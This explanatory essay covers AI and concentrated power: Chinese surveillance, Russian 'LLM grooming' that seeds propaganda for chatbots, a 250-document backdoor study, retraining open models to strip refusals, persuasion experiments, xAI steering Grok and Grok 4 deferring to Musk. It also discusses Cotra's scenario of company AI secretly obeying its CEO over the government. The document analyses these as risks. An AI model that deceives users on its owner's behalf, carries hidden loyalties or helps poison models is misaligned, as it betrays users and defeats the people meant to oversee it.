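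AI could also leave a dictator worse informed. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI may reinforce an autocrat's mistakes, because a censored society produces little information that could correct them. A model trained on censored posts will learn what people think is safe to write. The leadership could keep an uncensored model for itself, but people who are afraid will still hide their opinions from it.

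### The argument that democracies must get there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it matters enormously who builds superintelligence first, because an AI-run dictatorship could last indefinitely. He expects superintelligence to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, and he argues that a dictator who had it could replace his soldiers and police with machines that never rebel. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to get there first, with a large enough lead to slow down and make sure their AI is safe.

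Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would get ahead by building AI quickly and denying its rivals advanced chips. It would then use its military superiority to pressure them and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they saw they would do better to join. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the *Washington Post* that year that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI, and that there was no third option.

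Their case is persuasive mainly because the two systems differ so much in how they treat people who object. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company sued and won in one of two courts, while the people on the Aksu list never saw a judge. A government that detained so many people using simple rules and tired officials would be frightening if it had better technology.

The physicist Max Tegmark objects that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so neither country would win such a race. Aschenbrenner answers that a large lead would leave time to solve the problem. But if China keeps up, both sides will have less time than if they had never raced.

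### What China's leaders say they want

Chinese leaders mostly talk about AI as something to spread through the economy and the government. Their "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and industries use it. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the leadership has overcome its earlier hesitations and wants officials to use AI in everything from agriculture to the judiciary. Spreading AI in this way is different from trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of China racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help start one.

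Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. If a Chinese company came close to building it, the Party would almost certainly take control, whatever its plans are now.

Chinese officials do stress human control. Xi Jinping told other Party leaders in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In November 2024, he and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The committee that drafts China's AI standards also warned in 2024 that future systems might seek power and compete with humans for control.

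That committee also drafts the censorship standards for chatbots. Ryan and colleagues argue that "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, as the phrase is used in Chinese documents, mainly means AI that is safe for the regime. But a regime so concerned with its own safety has good reason to fear a superintelligence. It already worries about what a chatbot might say, and it would take a great risk by giving an army to a system its leaders could not understand.

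Even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous to China's leaders, because somebody has to give it instructions. A security chief or an engineer who could secretly change those instructions might overthrow the leader without military support. Such fears could make the Party cautious, or they could lead it to build the system anyway and give only a handful of people access, particularly if it believed that the United States was about to build one.

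### Who benefits from an American lead

China is unlikely to pull ahead soon because it has far less compute than the United States, partly as a result of American limits on chip exports. This gap could be both a reason to keep the limits, as supporters of the race believe, and evidence that the United States can be more careful without losing its lead, as critics believe.

The shortage does little to help people in Xinjiang, though. IJOP relied mostly on simple rules, and the people behind the "cyber special operations" used open-weight models. China can keep improving its surveillance while it remains months behind in the most advanced AI. An American superintelligence might protect other countries from a Chinese one, but it would not free anyone in China unless its owner used it to coerce the Chinese government. Trying to do that could start a war.

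### The same powers at home

The race with China can also weaken the limits on power that make it better for a democracy to win. President Trump gave the race as his reason for rejecting a 90-day government review of new models. Someone could give the same reason for keeping a powerful system secret from Congress, or for using it on Americans suspected of helping China.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared IJOP with AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. The American example was a network of license plate readers, and the British one was a fleet of police vans with facial recognition. The researchers found that systems in democracies also had features that help authoritarian rule, although they had expected these features to vary greatly between types of government. For example, governments used administrative records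 for policing, and staff ignored rules meant to keep humans in charge of decisions.

The comparison suggests that democracies already have many of the same tools as China. They don't use them as China does mostly because courts, legislators and voters can object. The comparison deliberately leaves out the scale and purpose of each system, so it does not show that an American license plate reader is as harmful as IJOP.

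Amodei, who still wants democracies to lead, accepts part of this criticism. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. The next month, the Pentagon broke with his company, partly over one such limit.

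## Russia: influence campaigns and the power of AI to persuade

On September 1, 2017, in a "science lesson" to open the school year, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever took the lead in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). People who worry about a race for superintelligence have quoted the remark ever since, usually without the rest of it. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) includes his comment that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He also promised that Russia would share its AI with other countries if it got ahead.

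Russia has not taken the lead in developing AI, so people mostly fear that it will use, copy or steal what others build, particularly to influence what foreigners believe.

### Russia's position in 2026

Putin has since revised his remark. At a conference in Moscow on November 26, 2026, he said that the situation had changed radically and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, as Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports. Russia is far behind in AI, so he has an obvious reason to say this.

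Putin now talks more about dependence on foreigners. Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) reports his fear that someone abroad will press a button and everything will stop working, or will secretly use the software for their own purposes. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. A year earlier, he said that language models could influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*).

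In July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law, which Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* summarizes. It covers models with more than a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That threshold is low, since some models that run on a phone are larger. Developers can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status. Either kind of model must run in Russian-owned data centers in Russia, and the government must find that it respects "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law has no list of banned topics, and Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* quotes none. Developers have to guess what officials will accept, so they will probably censor more than they need to.

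A national model may include foreign open-license components. Few models might qualify without this exception. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) finds that almost all of Russia's major models are based on foreign ones. A source quoted in Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) thought the state bank Sberbank's model would meet the stricter test for sovereign status.

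Russia also lacks chips. Its imports of AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, not counting some shipments through other countries. In May 2026, Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips. Some of the best Russian technologists have moved their businesses abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Nebius, a company that came out of the internet firm Yandex and sells computing power to Microsoft. Nebius could not have made that deal from Russia, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global company wants Russian agencies to have access to its data.

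### How Russia could get someone else's AI

Russia can get a powerful model without building one from scratch. Its agencies can download open-weight models and retrain them to stop them refusing requests. Russian developers can also question a better model millions of times and train their own on the answers, which gives their model some of the better one's ability at much lower cost.

Spies could also steal a model that its maker has not released. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Russia's foreign intelligence service has good hackers. In late 2023 they got into the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior executives, and they later reached some of the company's source code. Soviet spies set a precedent when they obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, which helped end the US nuclear monopoly in 1949.

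A stolen superintelligence would be less useful to Russia than to its original owner because Russia has few chips to run it on. Russia could not run enough copies to replace much of its workforce, but a hacking or propaganda operation might need only a few thousand, so Russia would probably use the model for that sort of work. The stolen model would also become outdated unless Russia could steal each new version.

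### Facial recognition and protest in Moscow

Russia monitors its own people with much the same tools as China, though less thoroughly. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his journey online, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of a solo demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had left the court's system by then.

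Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases that year and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Officers also used it to stop known activists in the metro on days when they expected a protest, before anyone had demonstrated. The Indian think tank Gateway House reports that systems made by NTechLab, a company partly owned by the state defense corporation Rostec, now cover most of Russia's regions.

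In October 2026 Putin called "digital totalitarianism" anti-human and a dead end, according to Moscow 24's *Путин назвал "цифровой тоталитаризм" при развитии ИИ антигуманным, мрачным и тупиковым* (2026). His own government, however, has used cameras in the metro to identify activists.

### How the Pravda network tries to reach chatbots

Foreigners are more likely to encounter Russian propaganda than Russian surveillance cameras, and some of that propaganda now seems to be written for machines to read. The clearest case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites named after the Russian word for "truth". It began in April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, found that TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, runs the network.

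The sites copy articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin bloggers, and republish them in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the sites put out 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. They have very few readers; one English-language site had 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

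Researchers concluded that the network was targeting AI models, and named the tactic "LLM grooming" after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, described the same idea to Russian officials in January 2025. He told them that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI."

The articles could reach a chatbot's answers through its training. Developers train models on text from across the web, and a claim that appears on thousands of pages in many languages can look well supported. Riddle, a journal about Russia, notes that this can happen both in a model's original training and in later updates. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute showed in October 2025 that as few as 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, but the trigger only made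 the models produce gibberish. Getting a model to present a claim as true when many honest pages contradict it is probably much harder, and developers filter out much repetitive text.

Propagandists can influence chatbots more easily through web search. Many chatbots answer questions about the news by searching the web and summarizing a few of the top results, so a propagandist only needs a page that ranks highly for the question. The Pravda sites use standard marketing tricks to rise in search results, and people have added links to them in Wikipedia articles, which makes the sites look more important. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini had used the network's articles without mentioning its links to Russia.

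One false story was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. The platform was never available in Ukraine. Reputable newspapers had little reason to write about a ban that had not happened, so anyone searching for it would mostly find the false story. When testers asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned the platform, six repeated the claim as fact.

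### How often chatbots repeat the propaganda

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

The testers gave each chatbot three prompts about each of 15 false claims. One was an innocent question, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither, according to the AI Incident Database's full copy of the audit (2025).

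An ordinary user would get false answers far less often than that, because every question in the audit was about a known falsehood and a third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation. The audit also does not show that the Pravda network caused all the errors. Only 56 answers linked to its articles, so at least 95 of the false ones did not, though two of the chatbots never gave sources and could have used the articles without linking to them. The network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have found them in the original sources.

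*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study published in the Harvard Misinformation Review in October 2025, found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked each of four chatbots 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those citations were used to support a falsehood.

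The researchers also disputed the cause. If the network had corrupted the models, they reasoned, its articles should appear in answers to many kinds of questions. Instead, nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and think foreign manipulation matters less.

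The two explanations can both be true, because a person who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered. Lawfare describes both accidental repetition and deliberate attempts to corrupt the models, and the researchers who blame data voids accept that someone can create one on purpose. Their evidence counts against the idea that millions of articles have changed chatbots' answers in general. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is for reputable sources to publish corrections quickly.

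Later tests covered other Russian outlets. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled media. A chatbot might cite these outlets without endorsing their claims, for example to explain the Kremlin's position.

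In the newest measurement, from July 2026, researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the group's material in a way that could help the propagandists. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

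| Test | What it covered | Answers that helped the propaganda | Answers that cited the outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, Pravda claims | 34% | 12% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, mostly Pravda claims | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, war in Ukraine | not measured | nearly 20% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 models, fake rights group's claims | 17% | not given |

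These percentages do not show a trend, because each group asked different questions and counted different things. The Demos test also used old or small models. OpenAI objected that its model in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been retired and had never been used in the public version of ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary users come across this material, which would be the most useful number.

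A more capable chatbot should be harder to manipulate this way. It could detect that 50 articles all came from one source, or that a human rights group's founder was a mercenary. Only people who don't control the model need to seed the web to influence it.

### What Russian campaigns have achieved so far

Russian operations also use AI to write propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a fake American news site that researchers have linked to Dougan. After the site began using an OpenAI model in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

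Producing more propaganda may not help much if few people see it. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues examined Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election. One percent of the users they studied accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of those users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

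### Experiments on AI persuasion

A conversation with a chatbot can change people's minds much more than a social media post can. The best measurements come from two large studies published on December 4, 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

For the *Science* paper *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for several minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade. They report the effects in percentage points, which are points on this scale, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

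The most persuasive AI setup moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original change.

In this study, giving the AI personal information about people added less than one point to its persuasive effect, though many people expect AI to persuade by learning each person's weaknesses. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, increasing the effect by up to 51%, as did better instructions, which added up to 27%. The best instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence. With the special training, a small open-weight model became about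 as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a government with few chips could already build a persuasive model.

The same methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive setup, compared with 16% on average. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. A model that has to produce more than 20 factual claims in a short conversation apparently runs out of true ones and starts making up others.

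*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether talking to an AI model could change people's support for real candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times that of typical video advertisements in earlier elections, and part of it remained more than a month later.

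Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. The models mostly relied on politeness and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested whether AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In the study, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief in the theory as at reducing it, and the ordinary version did almost as well. But telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a second conversation that corrected the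 errors reversed the new beliefs.

### What this implies about a superintelligent persuader

The people in these experiments were paid to take part. Outside a laboratory, a campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Most have no wish to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with one, and greater intelligence would not give them more time to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, but they thought that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand.

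Persuasion seems to work best where it has little competition. The effects in the United States may have been small because voters already knew so much about Trump; they were larger in Canada and Poland. Pravda's articles did best on subjects that nobody else had covered. If many groups had equally good AI, their messages might partly cancel out, as campaign advertising often does.

These studies don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive AI could become. The models they tested are much weaker than those of December 2026, let alone a superintelligence. If the measured trend continued, a thousandfold increase in compute would add only about five points, but a superintelligence might find methods that no current model uses. It would also know more facts, so it could stay persuasive without making things up, which would remove one of the best ways to catch a dishonest persuader. A model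 can mislead people with true statements alone, for example by describing only the crimes that immigrants commit.

Whoever controls a widely used assistant would already have the attention that a campaign has to win. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of a country's voters to talk to its chatbot and moves each by four points. That changes the national average by 0.04 points. An assistant that half the voters use could change it by two points if it had the same effect on each. It could also repeat the message the next day, before the effect faded. Its owner can change what it tells all users at once, as one American company has already done with its chatbot's political answers.

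An AI assistant can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues gave participants a writing tool that suggested biased endings for their sentences. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' opinions moved in the direction of the tool's bias and that most of them did not notice. Warning them about the bias did not reduce the shift. A biased assistant would also be harder to check than a separate propaganda site, because people who suspected the site could ask their assistant about it.

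Whoever controls an AI might also gain more by persuading a few important people than millions of ordinary ones. A general or minister who relies on an AI adviser for months gives it far more time to persuade them than any of these experiments did. Nobody has tested this kind of persuasion, which could matter more than influencing elections in a country where elections decide little.

Russia doesn't control a popular Western assistant, so its propagandists have to place articles where foreign chatbots might find them. But it also hopes to get its own assistants into other countries. Sberbank is offering its models to countries in Africa, Latin America and elsewhere that want a national AI system but can't afford to develop one. The bank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. The Atlantic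 Council notes that the new law does not settle whether buyers would get a copy they could run and change themselves, or only a service managed by Russians. A managed service would give Moscow the kind of influence over those countries that Putin fears foreigners have over Russia.

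## A private company in control of superintelligence

Some founders of today's leading AI companies feared from the beginning that one company, or one man, would control superintelligence. Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's AI company, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that DeepMind might win with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

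### The founders' quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders soon became suspicious of each other. By 2017 they were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. On September 20, cofounders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk and Altman, warning Musk that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The email later came out in a lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

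Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he didn't want to control AGI. But he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, and they doubted that he would step back once the company was succeeding. Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, and argued that the founders should not set up the company in a way that would let Musk create one.

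They were uneasy about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing. They also admitted they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about money. Musk replied that this was "the final straw". He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of enriching themselves at a charity's expense. OpenAI says Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and left when he didn't get majority ownership and full control. The trial ended on May 18, 2026. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not decide whether the accusations were true, according to The Decoder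 (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

In the emails, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their freedom to quit was their greatest power. They answered that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. This disagreement was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff got their way because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI did most of a company's work, the company could ignore such a threat, and its chief executive would have to fear only the board.

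### How xAI changed Grok's political answers

Musk's own company, xAI, has provided the clearest public example of an owner changing what an AI system tells people. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Like its competitors, xAI gives Grok a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. An engineer can change a sentence of the prompt in minutes and affect every user.

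In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions briefly blocked sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for this (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). In May, a staff member acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the warning.

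The changes to Grok that summer were company policy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions, using the instructions xAI had given it at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the instructions from May. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the instructions in place on July 6, which allowed "politically incorrect" answers, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

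By July 11 the changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Musk's control was clumsy in other ways. Soon after xAI encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company apologized. But a version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

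The next model, Grok 4, deferred to Musk without being instructed to. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying (*Grok*, 2025). xAI explained that when users asked what Grok "thought", the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. The company then told it to rely on its own analysis (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). In November 2025, Grok still told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James (Reuters, *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron*, 2025). Musk said that people had manipulated it, but The Daily Beast found that many of the questions had been open-ended.

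Grok 4 is in some ways the more worrying case. If xAI's explanation is right, even a company that sincerely wants a neutral adviser may end up with one that favors its owner. Outsiders noticed quickly because the model showed its searches, which included Musk's name. The bias would have been much harder to notice if the model had learned Musk's opinions in training and didn't have to look them up.

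A test in October 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a bias to an owner. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that when the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. Each model also refused hundreds of times. Of each model's 1,437 answers, including refusals, Grok recommended Republicans in 66% and GPT recommended Democrats in 75%. Local politics made little difference. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

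This doesn't show that Musk or Altman ordered anything. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, and both companies' ordinary chat apps declined to answer the question. Search results may explain much of Grok's preference, because when the researchers turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) says the researchers also saw extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, which leaves the cause uncertain. Political slant is also common among AI models. In a study described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models, and on 18 of 30 questions they saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

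### How a lead of a few months could become a large one

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, thinks a company could gain power that would be harder to avoid than a chatbot's politics, which people can escape by using another chatbot. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch AI-run fraud, police may need it to stop intelligent drones, and eventually every army would depend on it.

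Private control of AI is less dangerous while several companies sell similar models, because a government that distrusts one model can use another to check it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster, a company with a lead of a few months could soon have systems that no other system can defend against. Americans might then have to depend entirely on one company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

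The company could sell the government an AI that secretly put the chief executive's orders above the president's, which would be like having a government full of double agents. Or it could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra thinks both are plausible only if AI progress is very fast.

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a few months creates. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Six months is 1.67 doublings, so the leader's AI could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^1.67). If AI-run research shortened the doubling time to two weeks, six months would contain 13 doublings, and the factor would be about 8,000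 (2^13).

That gap would take six months to open, because the follower would keep improving at the old rate until it reached the point where the leader sped up.

| Time since the leader sped up | Size of its lead |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 12 times |
| 3 months | 160 times |
| 6 months | about 8,000 times |

These figures are only an illustration. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and a system that can handle a task twice as long is not twice as good at winning a war. Nobody has seen AI abilities double every two weeks, and that pace might not last six months, because research also needs chips and experiments that take time. The follower could hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or steal its model. The leader would also need factories to build weapons, however good its designs were.

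Cotra's argument requires only a lead large enough to defeat everyone else's defenses, not necessarily a factor of 8,000. Nobody knows how large that lead would have to be, but in some fields it could be small. A company that could find flaws in military software three months before anyone else might do a great deal of damage in that time.

### Whether a government could stop the company

A company has no territory and usually no army. Its data centers use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide and fairly easy to disconnect. The government can also freeze its bank accounts and arrest its executives. In June 2026, a directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. One reader of Cotra's article thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalize the AI companies than to be overpowered by one.

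The East India Company is a precedent both for a private company gaining the power of a state and for a government bringing such a company under control. It had an army of about 260,000 men in the early 1800s and ruled much of India. But its directors lived in London and needed Parliament to renew its charter. Parliament gradually tightened its control and abolished the company's rule in 1858. That took decades, and a legislature might not have that long to act against a company that controlled superintelligence.

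The government would also have to notice in time. Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves at first, and giving the NSA early access is officially voluntary. From outside, a data center where AI was rapidly improving itself might look much like one where AI was answering customers' questions.

Even a government that noticed might not want to act. A friendly company could offer a president better surveillance or help with an election, and would get protection from regulators and rivals in return. If hospitals, banks and the air force all depended on the company's AI, stopping using it could also hurt the country more than the company. One official has already admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly.

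A company is therefore more likely to get this kind of power by working with a government than by fighting one. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a fictional company called Apex AI gains it through three seats on a council, without violence. A government's threat to seize or disconnect a company is most credible early on, while the government can still manage without the company's products, but that is also when acting on the threat is hardest to justify.

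### Requiring companies to sell what they use

Cotra's first proposal is that any model a company uses internally should also be for sale to anyone. A company could then no longer keep a superintelligence to itself. If its AI found a flaw in the air force's software, the air force could buy the same AI and find the flaw too.

The drawback is that criminals could also buy the model. Under a strict version of Cotra's rule, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to a few dozen organizations at first. It would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A law could limit sales to approved buyers, but then whoever approved them would gain power. If the government were the only approved buyer of the best model, the rule would protect the government from the company, but everyone else would have to trust both.

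Buyers would not be able to use the model as much as the company selling it. The company might run a million copies at cost, while a government agency with a fixed budget paid full price for 10,000. And if the company had trained the model to favor its chief executive, the model's advice to buyers would put the chief executive's interests ahead of theirs.

An alternative is to keep several companies at the same level of AI capability, so that each can check the others. This would be hard to arrange, and Cotra points out that it conflicts with making AI safe, because companies in a close race have less time for caution.

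### Making AI obey the law before its maker

Second, she proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly retrain them. If a chief executive told a law-following AI to hide a new model's abilities from government inspectors, it would refuse, whereas an AI loyal to the company would comply.

A law-following AI would help most against crimes that are easy to recognize and much less against legal abuses, such as using purchased location data to profile everyone in Ohio. In China, it might have to help with censorship. Someone who already controlled a country's courts and legislature could change the law, and the AI would obey the new one.

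Some companies have written rules that go beyond the law. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave. It tells Claude not to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have usually needed to seize power. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, commits the company not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It also bars the models from treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal of their own.

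Publishing these rules lets outsiders compare them with what the models do. But the companies wrote the rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialized models don't fully fit it. The greatest danger may come from a model that no outsider has seen. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining, even when Claude refuses a request. That makes sense while nobody can be sure a model's judgment is sound, because people need to be able to correct its mistakes. But a chief executive could then have Claude retrained to comply, so preventing misuse would depend largely on Cotra's internal controls.

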